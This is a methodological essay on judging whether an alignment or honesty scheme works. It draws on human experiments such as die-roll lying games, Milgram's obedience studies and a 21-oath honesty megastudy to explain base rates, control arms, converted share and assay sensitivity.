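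The Danish tax authority provided a test with larger sums and a longer period. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, of whom a random half received a thorough audit. Employers and banks report much of people's income to the authority themselves, so a taxpayer who leaves out a salary contradicts a figure that the authority already has. On income of this kind, evasion was close to zero. On income that only the taxpayer reported, it was substantial. (Auditors miss some evasion, so the true gap may be wider.)

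The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to prevent. A test on salaried income alone would therefore have found nearly perfect honesty whether or not the letters worked.

### Four reasons to behave well

The Danish results show that good behaviour in a trial needn't come from good character. A subject might behave well out of conscience, obedience to the experimenter or fear of getting caught, or because nothing tempted them to misbehave. A single trial may give the same result in all four cases, but the results would differ if the experimenter left the room, the chance of exposure vanished or the prize grew.

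Lack of temptation is the easiest to overlook. Half the people who toss a coin for a prize win it honestly, and others may not want it. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, Data Colada blog, 2023) discusses a study in which people in 16 countries tossed a coin for a Lindt chocolate under three conditions. In 11 of the 48 samples, the figures implied that nobody had lied. Those people may have been unusually honest, or they may not have cared for the chocolate. Some of these results may also be due to chance, and the study's lead author stressed that a total consistent with no lying doesn't prove that nobody lied.

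Fear of being caught is easier to isolate. In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) had students in San Diego play one of two games. In the first, students rolled a die in private and were paid if they reported a five, though some might have worried that the experimenters could find out what they rolled. In the second, called the "mind game", students silently thought of a number, rolled the die, and were paid if they said the two matched. A hidden camera or loaded die could not expose a lie in the mind game, because only the student knew the number. An honest student had a one in six chance of winning either game, so a rate of claimed wins above 16.7% suggests lying.

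The table gives the share of students who claimed to win. It also gives estimates, calculated from that share for this analysis, of how many students told the truth among those who could gain by lying. The estimates assume that nobody lied in order to lose.

| Prize | Claimed a win, die game | Honest, die game | Claimed a win, mind game | Honest, mind game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 90% | 32% | 82% |
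| $5 | 29% | 85% | 47% | 64% |
| $20 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 71% |
| $50 | 23% | 92% | 49% | 61% |

Each estimate comes from only 75 students, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. But at $50, the difference between the games is too large to be due to chance. Students from the same university, with the same prize and the same odds, had a base rate of about 92% in one game and 61% in the other. Kajackaite and Gneezy acknowledge that students may also find it easier to fool themselves in the mind game, by "remembering" the number they happened to roll. They argue that this wouldn't explain why lying in the mind game increased with the prize.

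People become more honest when a computer generates the number, which lets the experimenter know the truth. Abeler and colleagues found this in a new experiment, despite using a double-blind procedure to reassure subjects that a lie would have no consequences. The effect seems particularly strong online. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) concludes that online experiments of this type are therefore more likely to find no significant difference between treatments. Such an experiment on an honesty scheme could easily miss a real effect, because fear of exposure would already have made most people honest.

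### Obedience

The psychiatrist Martin Orne looked for a task so pointless that experimental subjects would refuse to do it. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), he describes giving people 2,000 sheets of sums, taking away their watches, and telling them to keep working until he came back. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. He then told people to tear up each finished sheet before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal what an experimenter hopes to find, and he thought that many subjects try to be good subjects by producing that result.

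Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) is the more famous demonstration. An experimenter told 40 men to give another man what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 of them continued to 450 volts. If a human trial counted obedience as success, this would be a 65% success rate without any alignment scheme, even though most people would consider the instruction monstrous.

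Modern replications stop at 150 volts, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) found that 70% of American subjects were willing to go on past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of the original experiment. In a Polish replication by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017), 90% of subjects pressed the last of the ten switches. The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, argues that many of his subjects suspected the shocks were fake, so the original figure may exaggerate how many people would knowingly do harm. Obedience also depended heavily on whether the experimenter was in the room. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of Milgram's subjects continued to the end.

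Few experimenters press their subjects that hard. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how much ordinary hints matter by exaggerating them. They ran eleven standard tasks online with about 19,000 people. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and others read that they were expected to do less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a lying game scored from 0 to 1, the gap was negligible, with average reports of 0.537 and 0.530.

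Asking for a favour worked much better. When people read "You will do us a favor if" they did more, or less, than normal, the average gap between the two groups grew to 0.6 standard deviations. In the lying game, the average report was 0.606 among people asked to report higher and 0.510 among those asked to report lower. In a game where people could share money with a stranger, they gave away 25% when asked to give less and 43% when asked to give more.

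De Quidt and colleagues conclude that subjects' guesses about the hypothesis probably don't distort typical experiments much. That conclusion doesn't extend to trials of alignment schemes, because many schemes consist partly of telling the subject what the overseers want. An honour code is a written request for honesty, so it is more like asking subjects for a favour than hinting at the hypothesis. If students become more honest after signing one, they may be responding to the request alone, and a single polite sentence might have had the same effect. The improvement would be real, but it would depend on their wanting to please whoever had asked.

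### How much is conscience?

Good behaviour that isn't explained by fear, obedience or lack of temptation is presumably due to conscience. No experiment removes all three completely, but the mind game with a $50 prize comes fairly close. About 61% of the students who could have gained by lying in it told the truth. Some of them may have been following the instructions out of habit, and $50 may have been too little to tempt others. Kajackaite and Gneezy mention that when they asked a seminar audience of over 100 people whether they would lie if the benefit were large enough, all but one said yes.

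People are honest partly because they want to look honest. In one experiment, Abeler and colleagues had people draw from an urn and report whether they had drawn a winner. When the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won looks less suspicious when most people win, whereas the odds shouldn't matter to people who mind only the lie itself. Only explanations that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest passed all of the researchers' tests.

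Conscience is the most troublesome of the four reasons for an alignment scheme that is supposed to work whatever the agent's values are. An experimenter can hide the subjects' choices or raise the prize, but can't have people set aside their values. When honest people pass because of those values, the trial records false passes.

### Why there is no single human base rate

Averaging all these experiments would give an unreliable estimate of the human base rate of honesty. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled over 550 experiments and estimated that 30% of people lie in coin-flip tasks and 52% in die-roll tasks, which it defines as any with more than two outcomes. It also found strong signs of publication bias in almost every measure it examined, meaning that studies with certain results were more likely to be published.

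Simmons and colleagues doubt that such averages mean anything. The chocolate study alone contributed 48 separate results to the coin-flip figure, and counting it only once would raise the estimate from 30% to 35%. Another of the pooled results came from 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom claimed either of the two best-paid numbers. Honest rolls would produce that outcome less than 1% of the time, so the nuns may have lied to their own disadvantage. Nobody knows how much weight a proper average should give to such a group. Gerlach and colleagues replied that the two kinds of task still differed after corrections, at 30% and 50%, but agreed that the averages represent only the experiments that researchers happened to run. That limitation is enough to rule out using the averages to judge a human trial.

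The size of the prize has no consistent effect across the die-roll studies. Abeler and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar changes the average score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies, and by +0.003 in comparisons between treatments within a study. The prizes only went up to $50, so we can infer very little about prizes of $5,000. The data can't really support the paper's inference that even larger prizes are unlikely to make everyone lie to the maximum. If we extended the second estimate in a straight line, everyone would be lying to the maximum at a prize of around $250.

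Below $50, the effect of a larger prize seems to depend on whether people think anyone could find out that they lied. In the mind game, a larger prize led to more lying. But Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, recorded both the number each of their 560 subjects saw and the number the subject reported, and found much less lying when the payoffs ran from 4 to 24 euros than when they were lower. Subjects said afterwards that they hadn't worried about punishment, so perhaps they didn't want to look greedy.

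Some people are more honest when dishonesty would hurt someone else, though not in every setting. When Kajackaite and Gneezy arranged for each lie in the mind game to cost another student the prize, people lied about as much as before in three of the four prize groups. But in the wallet experiment, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useless to them but valuable to the owner. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by people who could lie together, also found less lying when it would hurt a third party. A plausible explanation is that people care more about someone locked out of his house than about a fellow student who misses out on a windfall.

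Culture has a large effect on whether people report a lost wallet and a smaller one on whether they lie about a die roll. The share of wallets that employees reported ranged from 14% to 76% by country, and differences in national wealth explained little of this. In the die-roll studies, no country's average score exceeded about 0.5, which for a coin toss would mean that half of those who could gain by lying did so. The effect of nationality therefore depends on the test, and die-roll results from one country are a poor guide to how many wallets people will report in another.

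The base rate of honesty also depends on who takes part. In one German experiment that Simmons and colleagues describe, students could roll a die in front of the experimenter for a two-euro prize or in private for a one-euro prize. The private game made financial sense only for someone who planned to cheat. About 47% of the students chose it and, judging by the results, all of them were willing to cheat. The base rate of honesty was therefore about 53% among all the students and close to zero among those who chose the private game. Volunteers for a trial of an honour code might instead be more honest than students in general, since a student who intends to cheat has little reason to sign up.

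Groups can behave differently even without such an obvious filter. Kajackaite and Gneezy contrast their students with a representative sample of Germans who tossed coins at home and reported the results by telephone. The Germans hardly cheated, although no one could have caught them lying. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the groups behaved differently.

### Choosing a reference class

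A reference class is the group of cases from which one takes a rate. The choice of class matters for base rates, as it did for I. J. Good's accused villager. For a human trial, "people" is too broad a class, and "these twenty students on this Tuesday" is too narrow, because it has no other members from which to take a rate.

An estimate of the base rate should start from a description of the trial: the task, the temptation, the period and the behaviour that counts as good. It should then draw on experiments that resemble the trial in the respects that affect the base rate most. On the evidence above, whether anyone could expose the subject matters more than the exact size of a small prize, and whether good behaviour takes effort or only restraint matters a lot. The subjects should also come from a similar population and have entered the experiment in a similar way. Where no experiment matches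 closely, the range should be widened, since averaging in more distant experiments makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant.

The base rate for an honour code in an unsupervised exam depends on whether cheating could be detected. If the students sit in one room, where a classmate might see them cheat, the die game is the closer match, and it suggests a base rate of 80% to 92%. If they take a quiz alone at home and nobody could ever trace the cheating, the mind game is closer, and it suggests 61% to 82%. Neither game is much evidence of how students would behave in an exam that decides who gets into medical school, because the students in San Diego did not have careers at stake.

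A reasonable range for b is 0.6 to 0.9 in a short trial where subjects could gain a modest sum from a lie that nobody could prove. The pooled average, read as a coin toss, is 0.77, although some countries would fall below 0.6. If subjects believe the overseers can check their behavior, b may be very close to 1, as it was for Danish salaries. If behaving well takes unrewarded effort, b could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.75, judging by the wallets. These experiments provide no figure for temptations large enough to change somebody's life.

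A range for b as wide as 0.6 to 0.9 leaves it very uncertain how strong the evidence can be. If 20 people who could all gain by lying take part in a trial and all tell the truth, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/b²⁰, which is about 27,000 if b is 0.6 but only about 8 if b is 0.9. If every value in the range is equally plausible, averaging b²⁰ over the range gives a maximum of about 58, much nearer the cautious end. Researchers can therefore use published base rates to recognize that a trial will be too easy, but rarely to determine how much a success proves. It is better to measure b directly with a control arm, a randomly chosen group of subjects who do the same task without the scheme, as researchers did in a large study of honesty oaths.

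## How can the scheme's own contribution be measured?

A control arm needs the same reward and instructions as the group that gets the scheme, and participants must be assigned to the two groups at random. If students could choose whether to sign an honour code, the more honest ones would probably sign, and we would credit the code with honesty they already had. The psychologist Patricia Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, gives the example that mothers who breast-feed may be more absent-minded than those who don't, but may also lose more sleep, which would explain the difference by itself. Random assignment breaks links of this kind, so apart from the scheme, the two groups differ only by chance. The share of the control arm that behaves well is therefore an estimate of the base rate b for both groups.

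The obvious comparison is the difference p − b, where p is the success rate with the scheme and b is the rate without it. If 80% of students are honest without the code and 85% with it, the code has added five percentage points. This difference is the philosopher Ellery Eells's measure of how far a cause raises the probability of its effect. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) compares about a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and finds that researchers have often reinvented one another's.

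A university deciding whether to adopt a code needs the difference, because it shows how much the code would reduce cheating. But the difference is a misleading measure of how well the code reforms cheats, because it can't exceed 1 − b. If 95% of students are honest anyway, a code that reformed every cheat would raise honesty by five percentage points, the same as a code that reformed one cheat in ten where half the students cheat.

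### The converted share

A would-be defector is someone who would behave badly in the task if the scheme were absent. If the base rate is 80%, there are 20 of them among 100 students. Suppose the code makes a share c of the would-be defectors honest and has no effect on anyone else. The success rate with the code is then

p = b + c(1 − b)

which rearranges to

c = (p − b) / (1 − b)

The converted share is the proportional fall in bad behaviour. If honesty rises from 80% to 85%, bad behaviour falls from 20% to 15%, so the converted share is 5/20, or 25%. Epidemiologists calculate vaccine efficacy in the same way.

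Cheng reached the same formula while studying how people infer causes. She assumed that a cause and its background each have an independent chance of producing the effect. The effect is then absent only if both fail to produce it, so 1 − p = (1 − b)(1 − c). She called c the "causal power" of the cause.

*Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) illustrates causal power with two chemicals injected into mice. The first raises the number of mice that express one gene from 30 in 60 to 36 in 60. The second raises the number that express a different gene from 54 in 60 to all 60. Each chemical adds ten percentage points, but the first changed only six of the 30 mice that would not otherwise have expressed the gene, a causal power of 0.2, while the second changed all six such mice, a causal power of 1.

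For an alignment scheme, the converted share is usually the more useful figure, because overseers mainly want to know what the scheme does to agents that would otherwise misbehave. But the share can change with the strength of the temptation in the trial. When the temptation is weak, the only would-be defectors are people who would cheat for very little. A stronger temptation adds people who rarely cheat, and they may respond to the scheme differently.

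When everyone behaves well without the scheme, there is nobody to convert, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A doctor once tested Cheng for food allergies by scratching her back in a grid and putting a different food on each scratch. She was allergic to the scratches themselves, so hives came up at every one, even where there was no food, and the doctor could conclude nothing about the foods. Cheng also imagines an assistant who tests a headache drug on people who never get headaches, with or without it, and wrongly concludes that the drug is useless. Testing an honesty scheme on how Danish taxpayers report their salaries would be just as uninformative.

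The converted share is also unreliable when b is close to 1. If 98 of 100 students are honest without the code and all 100 are honest with it, the converted share is 100%, but it is based on only two students.

The formula assumes that the scheme makes nobody worse. Suppose 80% of students are honest with the code and 80% without it. The code may have done nothing, or it may have reformed all 20 would-be cheats in every hundred and provoked 20 of the other 80 into cheating, perhaps because they resented the suspicion. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a control arm, however large the trial, because nobody sees the same student sit the same exam both with and without the code. If the code provokes some students into cheating, the formula underestimates how many others it reformed. Researchers can look for groups whose behaviour got worse, but they would miss harm that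 was spread evenly across the subjects.

### Whether there is any effect at all

The converted share measures how strong an effect is, assuming there is one. In a small trial, a high share may be pure luck. Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote James Currie, an eighteenth-century doctor who faced a fever outbreak among sixteen people. He had seven of them doused with cold water, and all seven recovered. Two of the other nine died. The converted share is 100%, since none of the treated patients died. Currie went on to treat hundreds more.

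Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose a separate measure, causal support, for whether an effect exists. It compares the hypothesis that only background causes produce recovery with the hypothesis that the treatment also contributes. Causal support is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, which makes it a weight of evidence in I. J. Good's sense. Neither hypothesis specifies how often patients recover without the treatment or how strong the treatment is, so the calculation averages over the possible values, as with other Bayes factors.

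Suppose every base rate and every converted share from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand. Currie's results are then only about 2.6 times as probable if the cold water helped as if it didn't. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because Currie didn't choose his seven patients at random.

Liljeholm (2015) explains in *How multiple causes combine* that causal support is strongly positive when an effect very likely exists, strongly negative when it very likely doesn't, and near zero when it is unclear whether there is one. If everyone in both arms behaves well, causal support stays near zero. On the same assumptions as for Currie's patients, the likelihood ratio then stays below 1.4, however many people take part.

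Evidence for a small effect can also be strong. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite an estimate that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by only about 0.00083, yet it is well established that smoking causes lung cancer.

### A trial of 21 oaths

A promise to be honest is a simple alignment scheme, and researchers have tested it on thousands of people. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, ran a megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many interventions on the same task. (The journal version is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025).)

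The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers into odd and even online, and then reported their income. A 35% "tax" on the income they reported went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. The researchers knew what each person had earned, so they could count individual liars, which isn't possible when people roll a die in private.

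The researchers randomly assigned 953 people to a control arm with no oath and about a thousand to each of 21 oaths. One oath was a plain declaration that the person would provide honest information. The researchers chose the other 20 from 98 suggestions, partly by rating how effective they expected each one to be.

Without an oath, 31.3% of people under-reported their income. With the most effective oath, in which people promised to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", 18.5% under-reported. The converted share is therefore (31.3 − 18.5)/31.3, or about 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. Among people whose oath began "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens", 28.8% under-reported, which gives a converted share of 8%, with an interval of −5% to 19%. Across all 21 oaths, the converted share was about a fifth.

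The 41% figure is probably a little too high, because the best of 21 results is probably partly due to luck. Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this with James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards their common average. Their main measure was tax compliance, the share of true income that people reported. The correction reduced the best oath's estimated effect on compliance from 8.5 percentage points to 7.4. Reducing the converted share in the same proportion would give about 36%.

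Average compliance was higher with each of the 21 oaths than without an oath. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because all the oaths share one control arm. If the 953 people in it were unusually dishonest, every oath would look better than it was. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of dishonesty without an oath could be as low as 28.4%. In that case, the trust oath had no effect and the best oath's converted share was 35%. Researchers who test many schemes against one control arm should make that arm larger than the others.

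The results don't rule out hidden harm either. At the extreme, the best oath could have made every would-be liar honest while leading 27% of the people who would otherwise have been honest to lie. There is no sign that it did, but Zickfeld and colleagues note that some oaths in earlier experiments were counterproductive.

People in the control arm read nothing about honesty, so the measured effect of the oaths includes anything that a simple reminder would have achieved. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether swearing an oath works better than reading the same words without promising anything. They did compare the 20 elaborate oaths with the plain one, and none produced significantly higher compliance after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

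### How many subjects a trial needs

Suppose a researcher tries the best oath on new people to find out whether it has an effect of this size or none. Assume the base rate of honesty is exactly 68.7%, as in the control arm. Each honest subject multiplies the odds that the oath works by 81.5/68.7, or 1.19. Each dishonest subject multiplies them by 18.5/31.3, or 0.59. If 16 people out of 20 are honest, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.9. A success rate of 80% would be fairly common even without the oath.

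If the oath has this effect, the expected weight of evidence reaches one ban, a factor of ten, at about 55 subjects. Even then, the result has about a one in eight chance of favouring "no effect".

These figures assume the researcher knows b exactly. If the researcher can only estimate b from a control arm of the same size, reaching an expected factor of ten takes about 100 people in each arm, nearly four times as many in total.

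The megastudy had nearly 2,000 people in the two groups that matter here. Assuming every base rate and every converted share was equally plausible beforehand, its results are hundreds of millions of times as probable if the best oath had some effect as if it had none. Dividing this ratio by 21, to allow for having picked the best oath, still leaves over ten million. For the trust oath, the results are about three times as probable if it had no effect as if it had some, so its converted share of 8% may be due to chance alone. Someone who expected oaths to have only small effects would consider the evidence on the trust oath close to neutral.

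### Managers and crowd-workers

Smaller trials suggest that an oath's effect depends heavily on which kind of bad behaviour the researchers count. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021), 130 students from a French business school looked at a die roll on a screen and sent another person a message about it. The researchers invited 63 of them to sign a solemn oath beforehand, and all 63 did.

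Without an oath, about 33% of students told a lie that could earn them a little money and cost the other person five times as much. The paper reports that the oath reduced such lies by 70%, but its overall lying rates, 56% without the oath and 41% with it, imply a reduction of about 57%. Without an oath, 79% of students told a lie that benefited both people. The oath reduced these lies by only 14%, which could easily be due to chance.

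The wording of the instructions matters too. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with other students, in which the oath cut selfish lies from 35.7% to 16.7% when the instructions called a false message a lie. When the instructions used neutral language, the rate fell only from 41.7% to 36.7%. The converted share was therefore 53% when the instructions used the word "lie" and 12% when they were neutral.

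*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,366 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to toss a coin ten times, and paid them ten cents for each head they reported. Half were first invited to swear on their honour to answer truthfully. Of those invited, 12.9% reported ten heads, compared with 17.8% of the rest. An honest person would get ten heads about once in a thousand attempts. The average number of heads reported was 6.06 among those invited and 6.33 among the rest, both well above the honest average of 5. Many people answered within 30 seconds, too quickly to have tossed the coin ten times, and the oath made little difference to how many did so.

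| Trial | Bad behaviour | Without oath | With oath | Converted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, best oath | Under-reporting income | 31.3% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Megastudy, plain oath | Under-reporting income | 31.3% | 27.5% | 12% |
| Megastudy, trust oath | Under-reporting income | 31.3% | 28.8% | 8% |
| Future managers | Lies that hurt the other person | 33% | 14% | 57% |
| Future managers | Lies that benefit both people | 79% | 68% | 14% |
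| Crowd-workers | Reporting ten heads | 17.8% | 12.9% | 27% |
| Crowd-workers | Answering too fast to have tossed the coin | 42.6% | 40.0% | 6% |

The crowd-working experiment also shows how easily researchers could mistake selection for an effect. After workers in the control arm had reported how many heads they got, the researchers asked them to swear that the report was true. About 10% refused, and 62.3% of them had reported ten heads, compared with 12.8% of those who agreed. An oath taken afterwards can't have changed the reports, yet ignoring everyone who refused would make it look as effective as the oath taken beforehand. Researchers should therefore count everyone they offered the scheme to, including those who turned it down. The megastudy did this by counting the 2% of people who didn't commit to their oath.

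Larger bodies of evidence suggest that oaths typically have a small effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven experiments on 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico, in which oaths multiplied the odds of dishonesty by 0.79. If 31.3% of people would otherwise lie, that is a converted share of about 15%. The oath seemed weaker when people also felt committed to a partner who stood to gain from their lies. According to the megastudy paper, field studies of oaths and pledges on tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results.

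### Why useless schemes can look effective

People tend to see an effect where there is none, which psychologists call a causal illusion, and they are especially prone to it when good outcomes are common. In Blanco and Matute's *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (2019), volunteers played scientists trying to hatch alien eggs into vulnerable mutants. They saw 50 eggs, one at a time, and chose whether to spray each with a chemical. The chemical did nothing, and 70% of the eggs produced mutants either way. The volunteers gave it an average rating of 51 on a scale from 0 ("not effective at all") to 100 ("perfectly effective"). In a second experiment, where 30% of the eggs produced mutants, the average rating was 24.

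The volunteers had seen both sprayed and unsprayed eggs, so they had something like a control arm. Those who rated the chemical at 51 even predicted fewer mutants among 100 sprayed eggs (52) than among 100 unsprayed ones (60). They seem not to have compared the two figures when they judged the chemical.

Learning the base rate first helped when the rate was high. Another group began by watching 20 unsprayed eggs, 14 of which produced mutants, and the researchers pointed out how high that number was. This group's average rating was 33, lower but still too high for a chemical that did nothing. When the base rate was low, learning it first made the illusion worse, raising the average rating from 24 to 32.

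These were small online experiments with an invented task, and professional researchers may do better. But most human trials use mild temptations, under which good behaviour is common and a useless scheme looks most effective. Reports of such trials would be less misleading if they gave the control arm's success rate before the scheme's.

### When a control arm is impossible

Some schemes cannot be tested with a control arm. No school could withhold moral education from a randomly chosen half of its pupils for ten years, and a scheme that works by changing a whole community leaves no unaffected members for comparison. Researchers then need another way to estimate what would have happened without the scheme.

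The success rate from an earlier group can be a misleading baseline. In one of the megastudy's pilot studies, people without an oath had an average tax compliance of 73%, compared with 82.3% in the main study. If the researchers had used the pilot as their baseline, doing nothing would have appeared to recover a third of the undeclared income.

A baseline can also be too high. One of the 21 oaths included the statement that 89% of participants in similar earlier studies had reported honestly, but only 68.7% of the megastudy's control arm did. Against a baseline of 89%, even the best oath would appear to have made people less honest.

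Using a cautious range for the base rate, b, avoids false precision but may leave the question open. Published experiments suggest that b lies between 0.6 and 0.9 in short trials with modest, untraceable gains, and the best oath's success rate of 81.5% falls within that range. If every base rate in the range and every converted share was equally plausible beforehand, 999 people with this success rate and no control arm would give a Bayes factor of about 0.8 for "some effect" over "no effect". The same 999 people provide overwhelming evidence of an effect when compared with the actual control arm.

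Past baselines work best when the base rate is reliably close to zero. Blanco and Matute point out that if three of ten flu patients recover after taking a new drug, nobody will be impressed, but if three of ten cancer patients do, most people will think the drug works. People know that almost everyone recovers from flu and that cancer rarely goes away by itself. For the same reason, an alignment scheme tested on a task that almost everyone fails could do without a control arm, but few tasks in honesty research have such a high failure rate.

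Another option is to ask people to forecast how subjects would behave without the scheme. Forecasts of human honesty have a poor record, as the lost-wallet experiment showed. In the megastudy, researchers asked several groups, including behavioural scientists, members of the public, finance professionals and three language models of the time, to predict the effect of each oath. None could predict which oaths would work best. Correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 and were lowest for the researchers who had helped design the study.

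Those researchers were better at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 3.5 percentage points of compliance, against 8.8 for the public. But oaths raised compliance by only 3.9 points on average, so their average error was almost as large as the effect. Forecasts are still worth recording before a trial, because a written record makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that they had always expected the subjects to behave badly.

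Researchers can also withdraw the scheme and see whether behaviour gets worse. If honesty falls when they remove an honour code, rises when they bring it back and falls again when they remove it a second time, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The subjects act as their own control group, although they may change with practice or guess what the researchers hope to see.

This method works only if the effect fades quickly, as an oath's may well do. In the megastudy, average compliance was 5.1 points higher among people who swore just before reporting their income than among people who took no oath. The gain was only 2.7 points for people who swore before the sorting task, which took at most two minutes. The method doesn't work for an upbringing, since nobody can withdraw it.

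## How can a trial be designed so that success means something?

The control arm in the oath megastudy showed that the best oath makes people more honest, but it didn't show which people. When subjects behave well under a scheme, the scheme may be inert, meaning they would have behaved equally well without it. It may be value-dependent, working only on people who already share some of the overseers' values. Or it may be value-independent, working whatever its subjects care about. Anyone who hopes to use a scheme on an unfamiliar kind of agent needs evidence that it is value-independent.

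Suppose, as an invented example, that without an honour code 80% of ordinary students are honest. Among students who see nothing wrong with cheating, only 20% behave honestly, and they do so because they fear getting caught or can't be bothered to cheat. Suppose also that where the code works, it makes half of the would-be cheats honest. The table gives the share of students who would be honest.

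| If the code is... | Ordinary students, no code | Ordinary students, code | Students who don't mind cheating, no code | Students who don't mind cheating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Value-dependent | 80% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Value-independent | 80% | 90% | 20% | 60% |

If a control arm has established the 80% baseline and 90 out of 100 ordinary students are honest with the code, the likelihood ratio is about 39 for either "value-dependent" or "value-independent" over "inert". Between those two hypotheses it is exactly 1. But if just ten students who don't mind cheating sign the code, and six of them are honest, the ratio is (0.6/0.2)⁶ × (0.4/0.8)⁴, or about 46, in favour of "value-independent" over "value-dependent".

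An ordinary sample, however, contains people with every degree of conscience. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, ran two experiments in which people earned money and then declared it for tax. An oath reduced the number of partial liars but not the number of chronic liars. The partial liars who responded became completely honest. The researchers concluded from people's response times and their consistency over several declarations that the oath changes only people with a weak preference for lying.

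That oath looks value-dependent, and reporting only the average effect would have hidden this. A converted share of 36% could mean that an oath reformed 36% of every kind of liar, or that it reformed 60% of the waverers, who made up three fifths of the liars, and none of the rest.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators face a version of this problem. Companies often compare a new drug with an established one instead of a placebo, hoping to show that the two do about equally well. If hay-fever patients recover on both drugs, both may have worked, or neither may have worked and the pollen season ended. The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) therefore accepts equal results as evidence for the new drug only if there is good reason to think that the old one worked in that trial. It defines a trial's assay sensitivity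 as its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

A trial can lose this ability if patients don't take the drug, don't have the disease, or tend to get better on their own, which leaves no room for the drug to help. The same is true of a trial of an honour code if students sign it without reading it, don't want to cheat, or would have been honest anyway. According to the guideline, trials for some conditions, including depression and anxiety, often fail to show that effective drugs beat a placebo. This tends to happen when many patients improve on the placebo or the drugs have small effects.

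The guideline also notes that a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has an incentive to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make the drug look no better than the placebo. A company that only has to show that its drug is no worse than another has less incentive to be careful, because it can benefit from the same mistakes. The same is true of researchers who count "nobody defected" as a success, since a dull task, a small prize or a sample of unusually nice students will all make success more likely.

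One remedy is a trial in which one group receives the new drug, another a drug known to work, and a third a placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial can evidently detect an effect. Honesty researchers could do the same with a measure that usually works, such as telling people that someone will check their reports. If that made no difference, the trial probably couldn't have detected a good scheme either.

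*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), a joke paper in the Christmas issue of the medical journal BMJ, describes the extreme case of a trial without assay sensitivity. The trial was real and randomised, and its 23 participants jumped from an aeroplane or helicopter parked on the ground, from an average height of 0.6 metres. Twelve wore parachutes and eleven wore empty backpacks, according to Scientific American's *Volunteers Jumped with or without a Parachute to Gauge Its Effectiveness*. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the trial found no benefit from parachutes.

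Practically nobody gets badly hurt by jumping 0.6 metres, so the parachute group's result, twelve people unharmed out of twelve, is as probable if parachutes are useless as if they work. Someone who saw only that group's results might wrongly credit the parachutes. The likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 with 12,000 more jumpers.

Of the 92 passengers the researchers approached, only those who could jump safely agreed to take part. The others were at an average height of 9,146 metres, travelling at 800 kilometres an hour. Ethics boards and volunteers screen out dangerous trials of alignment schemes in much the same way.

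### What a lower base rate buys

Suppose a scheme either has a converted share of c or is inert. Each success then multiplies the odds that it works by p/b, which equals 1 + c(1 − b)/b. Each defection multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − b), which equals 1 − c. If c is 36%, a success multiplies the odds by 1.02 when the base rate b is 95%, by 1.36 when it is 50%, by 2.08 when it is 25% and by 7.8 when it is 5%. A defection multiplies them by 0.64 in every case. Lowering the base rate therefore makes each success stronger evidence without changing the strength of each defection, provided c stays the same.

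Drug companies rely on similar arithmetic when they recruit patients at high risk. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) gives the example of a drug that halves mortality, from 10% to 5% among high-risk patients and from 1% to 0.5% among low-risk ones. A trial needs far fewer high-risk patients than low-risk ones to detect the same relative effect. In a trial of an alignment scheme, the people likely to defect correspond to the high-risk patients.

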